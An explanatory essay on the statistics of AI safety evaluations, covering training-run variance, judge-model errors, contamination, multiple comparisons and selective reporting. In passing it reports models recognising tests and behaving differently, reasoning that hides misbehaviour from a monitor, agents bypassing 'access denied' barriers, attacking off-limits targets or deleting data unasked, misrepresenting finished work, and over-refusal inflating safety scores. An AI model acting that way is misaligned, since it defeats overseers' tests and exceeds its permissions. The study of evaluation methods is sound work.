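To be detected with 80% power, the true gap would have to be 13.6 points with one model per recipe and 7.9 points with three. A researcher would need about 91 pretraining runs per recipe for a measured gap of one point to be significant, and about 186 to detect a true gap of one point with 80% power.

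All these thresholds use the spread estimated from the full set of 150 models. Researchers comparing two recipes with only three models each, and no outside estimate, would have to estimate the spread from those six models. That estimate would be so uncertain that the threshold would rise from 5.5 points to about 7.8.

### Why larger models may vary less or more

The models in this study are far smaller than the ones that system cards describe, mainly because of cost. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier project that pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. Their own results show no clear trend with model size. Among 12 models from one recipe, failure rates spanned 6 points at 150 million parameters, 14 at 300 million and 6 at one billion.

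Leading developers' models also fail much less often. The average failure rate of the 150 models was 52.8% when scored by the judge model and 27.8% after correction against human labels. On the corrected scale, the standard error of 3.44 points would probably be closer to two, though the gaps between recipes would also shrink.

The score of a model that fails 2% of the time has less room to vary. If a new training run changed the odds of failure by the same factor at every failure rate, an error of 3.44 points near 50% would correspond to about 0.3 points near 2%, and a gain from 98% to 99% could be significant even with one model on each side of the comparison. But that is only an assumption, and large developers' safety training may also include reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out and which could add variation. The threshold of 9.5 points therefore applies to one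 family of small models, and a developer of larger ones would have to measure the spread again.

### Two methods on the same base model

A developer can usually test a new safety method without repeating pretraining. Applying the old and new methods to the same base model removes much of the random variation from pretraining from the comparison. If the base model affects both methods equally, only the post-training seeds matter. With the standard deviation of 2.1 points from the 150 models, a gap would have to be about 5.8 points to be significant with one seed per method, and about 2.9 points with four.

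Chang and colleagues made such a comparison by replacing the safety examples in post-training with the same number of examples from other public data sets. They had expected the new examples to make the models more vulnerable. Instead, the average failure rate fell from 49% to 25% on three base models from one recipe, and from 52% to 36% and 52% to 38% on two other recipes. Chance in training cannot plausibly explain drops of 14 to 24 points across nine pretraining runs, so this is good evidence that replacing the safety examples lowered the failure rate, at least for small models.

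However, base models may respond differently to the same training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an experiment that continued the pretraining of one partly trained model in six branches. The branches differed only in the last 500 million tokens of text, about 1% of the total. All six then received the same instruction training, which included examples of refusal. At that point they were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

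The team then trained every branch further on the same pairs of better and worse answers, which rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in a branch that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in one that had finished on harmful scenarios and safety critiques. The difference of 8.2 points, which the earlier scores had not predicted, had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds.

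Those three seeds varied the later stages of training but apparently not the final stretch of pretraining, so the 0.9 may not include all of the random variation. Other results support the direction of the effect. Lu and colleagues found it in a second model family and when they replaced the further training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, where the difference was 10.8 points.

The effect may be small for models with very long pretraining. When the 500 million tokens made up 0.1% of the earlier pretraining, the difference was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5, and at about 0.01% it was roughly half a point. The branch that kept more of its refusals was also not clearly safer. It refused more harmless requests too, and a classifier for harmful content showed at most a weak difference between the two branches.

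Even so, the experiment shows a risk in testing a safety method on a single base model, because two base models that seem equally safe can react differently to the same training. Using several post-training seeds on one base model can show that a method works on that model, but showing that it works more generally requires several base models.

### Claims about a checkpoint and about a method

Suppose a developer tests checkpoints A and B on 100,000 independent questions each, and they score 98% and 99%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.05 points and z is about 18, so the gap is too large to be due to chance in the questions and answers. The developer can fairly say that checkpoint B scores better than checkpoint A on questions of this kind, as long as B was not picked as the best of many copies.

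If B came from a new safety method, the same test does not show that the method makes models safer. For a claim about the method, the 100,000 answers from one training run form a single cluster and count as one observation. With one checkpoint per method, the developer can't estimate how much training runs vary.

A school that tries a new textbook in one class and keeps the old one in another has the same problem. A longer exam would measure the difference between the classes more precisely, but the difference might come from a better teacher rather than the textbook. The school would need to try each textbook in more classes to separate the two effects.

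Someone deciding whether to use checkpoint B needs only the claim about the checkpoint, because B is the model they will run. A developer planning to use the method on the next model needs the broader claim. Retraining can also make earlier safety findings out of date. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on models trained with the same recipe. When two models came from different pretraining runs, the same template was the most effective on both in only 27% of pairs. When only the post-training seed differed, the figure was 67%.

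Researchers can test a method without knowing how much training runs vary, by checking whether every model trained with the new method scores higher than every model trained with the old one. With three independent runs per method, this happens by chance in one case out of 20 if the methods are equally good. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, so the p-value is 0.10, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. With four runs per method, the same result has a two-sided p-value of 0.03.

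## Grading errors and tests that miss their target

Adding questions, answers or training runs shrinks the errors described so far, but it doesn't shrink systematic errors, which push the score in the same direction every time. In AI safety tests, systematic errors come from the grader or from a test that measures something other than safety.

### A judge that treats two models differently

A judge model can miss an unsafe answer, or raise a false alarm by flagging a safe one. Its catch rate is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe answers it flags. Together they determine the score:

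measured failure rate = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Even the newest models make both errors. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) gave several judge models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. GPT-6 Astra flagged 79% of the harmful ones and 15% of the harmless ones. (These were plain requests, and a judge's error rates may be different for answers.)

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, it makes a real gap look smaller but can't create one. For example, if it flags 90% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones, true failure rates of 2% and 1% appear as 2.8% and 1.9%, so a halving looks like a drop of about a third.

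If the judge's error rates differ between two models, their measured failure rates can differ even when their true rates are the same. Suppose models A and B both fail on 2% of 5,000 questions, and the judge catches 90% of each model's failures. But it wrongly flags 1% of A's safe answers and 2% of B's, perhaps because B explains its refusals in more detail and the judge mistakes some of that detail for help.

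```
                                      A        B
unsafe answers flagged (of 100)      90       90
safe answers flagged (of 4,900)      49       98
total flagged                       139      188
measured failure rate              2.8%     3.8%
```

The gap is 0.98 points with a standard error of 0.36, so z is 2.76 and the p-value is about 0.006. A developer would conclude that A is safer, although the models are equally safe.

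A larger test makes this false gap more convincing. With 1,000 questions, the same judge would produce a gap with a p-value of about 0.22, which most people would rightly ignore. With 50,000 questions, z would be 8.7 and the false result would look certain. Asking each question several times or comparing the models question by question would not remove the gap either.

The arithmetic is correct. A p-value of 0.006 means such an uneven count would be rare if the models were equally safe and the judge made errors equally often on both. At least one of those conditions is probably false, but the p-value doesn't identify which. Under the ASA's first principle, a small p-value may cast doubt on the test's other assumptions instead of the null hypothesis.

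### Changing the judge

The instructions given to a judge can determine which of two models looks safer. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each version to grade the same set of answers, which six models had given to HarmBench's 400 requests.

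DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. With one version, GLM-5 failed on 7.9% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5.8%. Their order reversed with another version, where GLM-5 failed on 15.0% and Sonnet on 16.8%. Large differences persisted across versions, and DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12.

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate. The judge was least reliable on copyright requests, where failure rates varied by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. An evaluator could therefore remove much of the problem by reporting copyright results separately.

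Zhang also tried other judge models, but gave them different instructions, so the effects of model and wording are hard to separate. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* has a cleaner comparison. When a second judge model regraded answers from Gemini, the unsafe rate rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the difference being studied, between two ways of presenting the requests, fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. The answers on both sides of that comparison came from the same model, which probably made the judge's errors more alike.

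Human labels confirm that judges grade some models more accurately than others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, all from four open models. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 of these answers harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model being tested. These were hard cases, mostly from jailbreak attacks, so judges should do better on ordinary answers. Because people saw only flagged answers, the study provides little evidence of how many violations the first judge missed.

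### Correcting the score with human labels

If people label a sample of the answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. For failure rates it becomes

f = (m − a) / (c − a)

where f is the corrected failure rate, m the measured one, a the judge's false alarm rate and c its catch rate. For A this gives (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2.0%, and for B (3.76 − 2) / (90 − 2), also 2.0%. The false gap disappears.

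The correction adds uncertainty, because a and c are themselves estimates:

SE² = [ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − f)² × a(1 − a)/n_safe + f² × c(1 − c)/n_unsafe ] / (c − a)²

Here n is the number of graded answers, and n_safe and n_unsafe are the numbers of answers that people labelled safe and unsafe. When nearly all answers are safe, the middle term dominates, so it is most important to measure the false alarm rate carefully.

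Suppose people label 600 random answers from each model in the example. The table compares ways of using those labels, treating the two models' results as independent.

| Grading method | False gap (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 answers per model | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 600 human labels per model | 0 | 0.93 |
| People alone, 600 answers per model | 0 | 0.81 |
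| Judge and the same 600 labels, combined by PPI++ | 0 | 0.60 |
| People alone, all 5,000 answers per model | 0 | 0.28 |

The corrected score is less precise than the human labels alone, so using the judge doesn't help here. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, when the true failure rate is 2%, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right more than 98% of the time for the corrected score to be more precise than human grading of the same number of answers. The correction is most useful when failure rates are near 50%.

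PPI++, a form of "prediction-powered inference", makes better use of the labels:

estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

If the judge flags a larger share of answers in the full test than in the labelled sample, the sample probably contained too few failures, and the estimate moves up. PPI++ chooses λ, the weight on this adjustment, to minimize the estimate's error. If the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. Even with PPI++, a gap in this example would have to be about 1.2 points to reach significance.

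To save money, a developer may want to measure the judge's errors on one model and use them for both. In the example, applying A's error rates to B would raise the false gap from 0.98 to 1.10 points. Lee and colleagues show that labels from elsewhere are acceptable if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly good or bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge rather than safety, and found that it can fail badly.

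On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. A correction that applied the same error rates to both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, the models were practically tied, but the judge's grades showed a significant gap of 4.6 points.

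Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents significance tests that account for the judge's errors, for developers who only need to know whether a failure rate exceeds a fixed limit.

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, which is a strong assumption when failures are rare. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers agreed with their outside labellers on 95% of the 90 answers they checked. If the true failure rate is 2% and labellers wrongly mark 2% of safe answers as unsafe, there will be about as many false failures as real ones.

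### Test questions in the training data

Suppose the grading is perfect and B really fails less often than A on the benchmark. The null hypothesis is then false, but B may still be no safer in use. Concluding that B is safer in use also requires assuming that the benchmark represents the requests it stands for, and the p-value doesn't test that assumption.

The assumption fails if a model was trained on the test questions, since it may have learned to refuse those without learning to refuse similar ones. Public safety benchmarks are especially prone to this contamination because developers collect known jailbreaks to train against. Chang and colleagues found that some of their benchmark prompts also appeared in the public safety data they used for training. They removed these by searching for shared eight-token sequences, which would miss paraphrases and translations.

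A benchmark of hacking skill suggests how large the effect could be. The model's score fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI figures relayed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that drop may be because the new vulnerabilities were harder to exploit.

The best defence against memorization is to write new questions after training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test built this way, in which models encounter a barrier such as an "access denied" message. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have memorized these questions, although its training may have included similar tasks. In OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced no training data.

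### Questions chosen because an older model failed them

New questions can still favour the new model. OpenAI built one of its main benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and designed its fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier models. It warns that older models' low scores on these jailbreaks are therefore expected. A new model that is no safer overall will tend to score better on such questions, because some of its failures are on other questions.

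Chang and colleagues' data show how large this effect can be. They took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often and gave them to a second model, trained on the same data with a different pretraining seed. The second model failed about 7% less often than the first. If the first model failed on half of these prompts, the second would appear 3.5 percentage points safer, even though neither was trained with a better method. An evaluator can avoid this error by choosing questions without looking at either model's answers.

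### Refusing harmless requests

A model can raise its safety score by refusing more of everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested models on harmful requests disguised by a code. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of them, which could mean that it recognized the harm or that it refused any coded message. Only a test with harmless requests in the same code can distinguish these explanations.

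The paper also lists ten defects in its own testing and analysis. Six made models look safer than they were, and one made attacks look more successful. A broken test often records no successful attacks, and researchers who expect a model to be safe have little reason to look for a fault.

*RefusalBench* (2026) found that refusal rates ranked models wrongly on biology requests. It compares models by Youden's J, which here is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, so a model that refuses everything gets zero. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests but had a J near zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J.

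J gives the two error rates equal weight, so a developer who considers a missed bioweapons request far worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably prefer Opus. But the developer would need both rates to make that choice. OpenAI measures both and reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. If that holds, extra refusals can't explain the gain in safety.

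### Safety scores that track general capability

Stronger models understand instructions better and know more, which may raise a safety score without any change in safety training. HealthBench, which OpenAI describes as a test of health performance and safety, combines the two in one score. Astra scored 4.2 points higher than Sol on the professional version, but the combined score doesn't show how much of that gain came from better medical knowledge and how much from safer behaviour.

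Longer answers can score higher because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. On the main version of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, Sol was slightly ahead, 57.0 to 56.5.

Low capability can also make a model look safe, because the model may fail to decode a disguised request or give an answer too incoherent to use. An evaluator can look for either effect by plotting safety scores against general capability scores for many models and checking whether a new model scores as safer than others of similar ability. If it doesn't, the developer's safety method may have contributed nothing to its gain.

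Some tests make lack of capability an unlikely explanation for a safer result. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second target that was easier to attack but off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. Astra is the better hacker, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain its lower rate.

### Models that recognize a test

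A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may also behave worse, if it infers that its actions have no consequences. Either effect can distort a comparison when one model recognizes tests more often than the other. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, an open model mentioned being tested roughly twice as often after about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which was the only difference between the two versions.

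The same problem affects leading models. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused 79.8% of the time when their reasoning mentioned a safety test, more often than when it mentioned no test. This correlation may not be causal, because the requests that look most like tests may also be the most harmful.

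Experiments that change the model's reasoning give better evidence, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. In a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning a test raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on one benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on several open models.

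Both experiments examined test recognition that a model puts into words. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an Anthropic experiment that instead suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that learning about tests in training may make models act more safely even if they never mention being tested. An evaluator who searches only the model's written reasoning could miss this effect.

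Benchmark authors have responded by making tests more realistic. When Anthropic did this for Petri, its automated testing tool, most models misbehaved about as often as before, which suggests that recognizing the tests had not greatly changed the earlier results. Several models took fewer harmful actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the traps had become harder to notice and some models had missed them.

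OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' real work. A monitor model flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a difference with a p-value of about 0.0002. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is good evidence that test recognition visible in the models' reasoning doesn't explain the gain, although recognition that doesn't appear there might.

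Differences in what the monitor catches could also explain the gap. The monitor looks for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's, so the monitor may miss a larger share of Astra's violations. If there were no false alarms, it would have to catch Astra's violations less than half as often as Sol's to produce the whole gap. Checking this would require people to read many thousands of unflagged runs from each model, because serious violations are so rare.

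## Many comparisons and selective reporting

A safety evaluation usually covers many kinds of harm, and the people who run it decide which results to highlight. Their selection can make chance differences appear statistically significant, even when every question is well chosen and every answer is correctly graded.

At a significance level of 0.1, a test gives a false alarm in 10% of comparisons where nothing has changed. If a developer tests ten independent categories and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 20 categories, it is 88%. If the categories are correlated, false alarms tend to occur together, but they still average one for every ten unchanged categories.

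Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. Comparing two equally safe models on each combination at the 0.05 level would produce between five and six significant differences on average.

### The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests at a significance level of 0.1, each p-value has to be at or below 0.01 to count as significant. The chance of one or more false alarms across the ten tests is then at most 10%.

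In 1979 the statistician Sture Holm published a method that gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real changes. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, where α is the significance level. If it is at or below that threshold, the analyst compares the next one with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that result and all those with larger p-values as not significant.

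Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient method in 1995. It limits the average *share* of significant results that are false positives to α. The analyst sorts the p-values in the same way and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × α/m. The results with the k smallest p-values are significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

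Suppose a developer compares two models on ten categories at α = 0.1 and gets these p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0111 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.0143 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.160 | 0.0200 | 0.06 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.31 or more | 0.0250 to 0.1000 | 0.07 to 0.10 |

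Five categories are significant without a correction, and Bonferroni leaves one. Holm leaves two, because the second p-value, 0.011, just meets its threshold and the third, 0.033, does not. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. It keeps the third category, whose p-value is above its own threshold, because the fourth p-value meets its threshold.

### What a correction costs when the aim is to catch regressions

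A stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. If a category has truly become worse by an amount that an uncorrected test at 0.1 would detect 80% of the time, a test at Bonferroni's threshold for ten categories, 0.01, would detect it about 46% of the time. With 20 categories, that falls to about 37%. To get back to 80% with ten categories, the developer would need nearly 90% more test questions.

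Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what the developer will do with the result. When the aim is to catch regressions before a release, a false alarm wastes some staff time, but a missed regression may harm users, so an uncorrected test at the 0.1 level is reasonable. A developer who wants credit for an improvement has more reason to correct, because a false positive would mean publishing a false claim.

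The developer can reduce the conflict by screening every category at a lenient threshold and then retesting the flagged ones on new questions. A false alarm from the first round would be significant again in the same direction only about one time in 20.

### OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains an unusually clear example of uncorrected testing. To predict how often its new model, Sol, would break content rules in ordinary use, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the earlier GPT-5.5, removed the last answer and had Sol write a new one. An automated grader then labelled the new answers. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 regenerate answers and compared the two models' results, so that flaws in the procedure would affect both.

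OpenAI ran a two-sided Fisher test for each category at a significance level of 0.1, "without correcting for multiple comparisons". Two kinds of disallowed content changed significantly. Sexual content violations rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall and judged that the increase in sexual content didn't materially change the model's risk. A parallel analysis of dishonest behaviour also found two significant changes. Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresented finished work about 30% less often.

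*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the background paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracks 20 categories, 11 for content and nine for misaligned behaviour. If the card tested the same categories and they were independent, two equally safe models would show two or more significant content changes about 30% of the time, and four or more significant changes across all 20 categories about 13% of the time. The true figures are a little lower because Fisher's test gives somewhat fewer false alarms than its nominal level. A reader who knows only that four of 20 tests were significant can't rule out that all four were noise.

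The p-values could rule it out, but the card's text omits them. It also omits the number of conversations, which matters a great deal here. Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier deployments and about 700,000 from a fourth. The table gives approximate p-values from an exact test, calculated from the printed rates for three possible sample sizes.

| Conversations per model | p-value, sexual content | p-value, mental health | Significant after Holm for 11 categories |
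|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Neither |
| 200,000 | 0.012 | 0.057 | Neither |
| 400,000 | 0.0003 | 0.006 | Both |

The mental health result would not have been significant at the 0.1 level with 100,000 conversations, so OpenAI probably used more, though this is uncertain because the rates are rounded. With 200,000 conversations, the p-value for the increase in sexual content would be slightly above Holm's first threshold of 0.0091. With 400,000, both changes would be hard to dismiss.

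Even if the p-value were small, grader errors could explain the increase in sexual content. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. The increase is two answers in 10,000, and the grader would produce the same result if it wrongly flagged two more safe answers per 10,000 from Sol than from GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's disclosure is therefore useful, but it supports only a modest conclusion. A threshold that isn't corrected for multiple comparisons is suitable for flagging the rise in sexual content for a second test, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the model improved on mental health violations.

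Another of the card's findings is better supported. In simulated coding work by OpenAI staff, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. Agreement between two data sets protects against false alarms better than correcting one of them for multiple comparisons, unless errors by the same monitor explain both results.

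### Choices in comparing two models

Readers can correct for ten published comparisons, but not for comparisons that a developer tried and left out. Psychologists who could choose among outcomes, sample sizes and conditions raised their false positive rate to 60.7% in the simulations described earlier. People who evaluate AI models have their own set of choices:

| Choice | How much it can matter |
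|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Ten equally safe checkpoints will get ten different scores |
| Seed | A fine-tuned Llama model failed on 73% of requests with one training seed and 82% with another |
| Prompt format | Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5 without a system prompt and above it with one |
| Judge | Rewording the judge's instructions reversed the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Benchmark | Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 8.7 points on one version of HealthBench and trailed by 0.1 on another |
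| Baseline | Sol's mental health score was 17.1 points above GPT-5.5's and 0.6 above GPT-5.4's |

The last two rows come from the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI reported changes on all four versions of HealthBench: +8.7, +0.4, +1.6 and −0.1 points after adjusting for length. It recommends the version with the largest gain, HealthBench Professional, because improvements there have better predicted results on its other tests. That may well be right, and readers can weigh the recommendation against the other three scores, which are in the same table.

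The choice of baseline is easier to overlook. In simulated conversations about mental health, GPT-5.5 complied with policy in 82.0% of its messages, GPT-5.4 in 98.5% and Sol in 99.1%. The natural comparison, with the model just before Sol, would show a gain of 17.1 points, but Sol is only 0.6 points above GPT-5.4. On the extremism benchmark, Sol scores 3.7 points above GPT-5.5 and 3.8 below GPT-5.4, so the baseline determines whether the result is a gain or a loss. OpenAI also tests recent snapshots of its older models, so a baseline score can differ from the one published when that model came out.

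Choosing the best checkpoint is a form of multiple testing, even if nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that are all as safe as the old model, and each scores around 98% on 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is 0.44 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.7 points, above the true value on average. That checkpoint will look significantly safer than the old model (p < 0.05) about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a checkpoint chosen in advance. The bias is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because the luck in the choice of questions affects them all similarly.

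An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a checkpoint for a reason other than its score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside assessment of biological risk in which the testers had access to several checkpoints. They published results for the one they had been told was the representative launch candidate.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective disclosure among AI developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures popularity with users rather than safety. People compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the organizers let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they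 preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. The team found none from academic laboratories.

To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

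The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of roughly ±21 points, so if these are 95% intervals, the p-value for the gap is about 0.27. A company that published only the higher score would still gain four places. With 27 identical variants and the same margins, the best score would exceed the true value by about 21 points on average.

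Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of testing variants that differ in quality, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Some of that gain is legitimate, because a company that tries many variants and releases the best one may really have a better model. The rest is luck, and new votes on the chosen variant would remove it.

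Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They want the organizers to ban providers from withdrawing scores after submission and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time.

Chatbot Arena kept records that outsiders could study, but a developer that runs a safety benchmark on its own computers may leave no public trace of the variants it tried. Nobody knows how often developers select safety scores in this way. The leaderboard study shows only that some companies selected scores where the rules allowed it.

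### Why weak tests exaggerate

Selection can distort the result of even a single test if that result gets attention only when it is significant. Suppose a new model is truly one point safer and the standard error of the measured difference is 1.2 points, roughly what it would be for scores of 98% and 99% on 200 questions each. To reach p < 0.05, the measured gain must exceed 1.96 × 1.2, or about 2.4 points. An accurate measurement of one point would therefore fail the test, and any measured gain that passes would be more than twice the true gain.

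The test detects the gain only about 13% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about three points. In about 2% of the significant results, the safer model appears less safe.

More questions reduce the exaggeration, because measurements close to the true gain can then reach statistical significance too. The table assumes a true rise from 98% to 99%, separate questions for each model, and measured gains that follow a bell curve. The bell curve is only a rough approximation in the first row.

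| Questions per model | Standard error (points) | Power (%) | Average significant gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2 | 13 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 2,300 | 0.36 | 80 | 1.1 |

A confidence interval can help show that a measured gain may be exaggerated. For a measured gain of three points in the first row, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points and contains the true value of one, but a headline would more likely quote the three points. The same selective reporting probably helped to inflate the published effects in psychology.

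OpenAI singled out Sol's 40% rise in sexual content violations from a list because it was significant, so this rise is also likely to be smaller in a new sample. How much smaller again depends on the number of conversations.

A Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction makes exaggeration worse. In the first row, a threshold of 0.01 would admit only gains above 3.1 points. A developer who corrects for multiple comparisons should therefore publish the estimates for every category, including those that failed the test, so that an analyst who later combines several evaluations isn't limited to estimates that happened to be large enough to pass.

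### What researchers and developers disclose

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, mostly the later years, so current practice may be better. The percentage is approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately across all the review's questions. About 8% of the benchmarks measured alignment, but the review doesn't give a separate figure for them.

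Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions. This matters for the 16.0% of papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, because the usual error formulas assume the questions were drawn at random.

System cards vary a lot in how they report statistical significance, even within a single card. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI names the test and threshold it used for the simulated deployment. For image inputs, it writes that minor regressions "are not statistically significant", but doesn't name a test or give the number of images. It also writes that Sol reproduces errors reported by users "significantly less often" than GPT-5.5, which could be a statistical finding or could just mean "much less often".

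The card's main table of disallowed content gives scores to three decimals without question counts or error margins. Readers can sometimes work out the counts. On the gore benchmark, the seven models' scores include 0.877, 0.831, 0.708 and 0.585, and all seven match whole numbers of safe answers out of 65. The extremism scores all fit 53. (Multiples of these numbers would fit too, but it would be a coincidence for every score to land on them.)

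If those counts are right, Sol failed twice on extremism and GPT-5.5 four times, which accounts for Sol's 3.7-point lead. On gore, where OpenAI acknowledges a decline, GPT-5.5 failed 13 times, Sol 19, and the smaller models Terra and Luna 26 and 27. Fisher's test against GPT-5.5 gives p-values of about 0.31 for Sol, 0.02 for Terra and 0.01 for Luna. The evidence for Sol alone is weak, but all three new models did worse, which makes OpenAI's reading plausible. However, all three are compared with the same GPT-5.5 result, so if that result was lucky, all three declines would look larger than they are.

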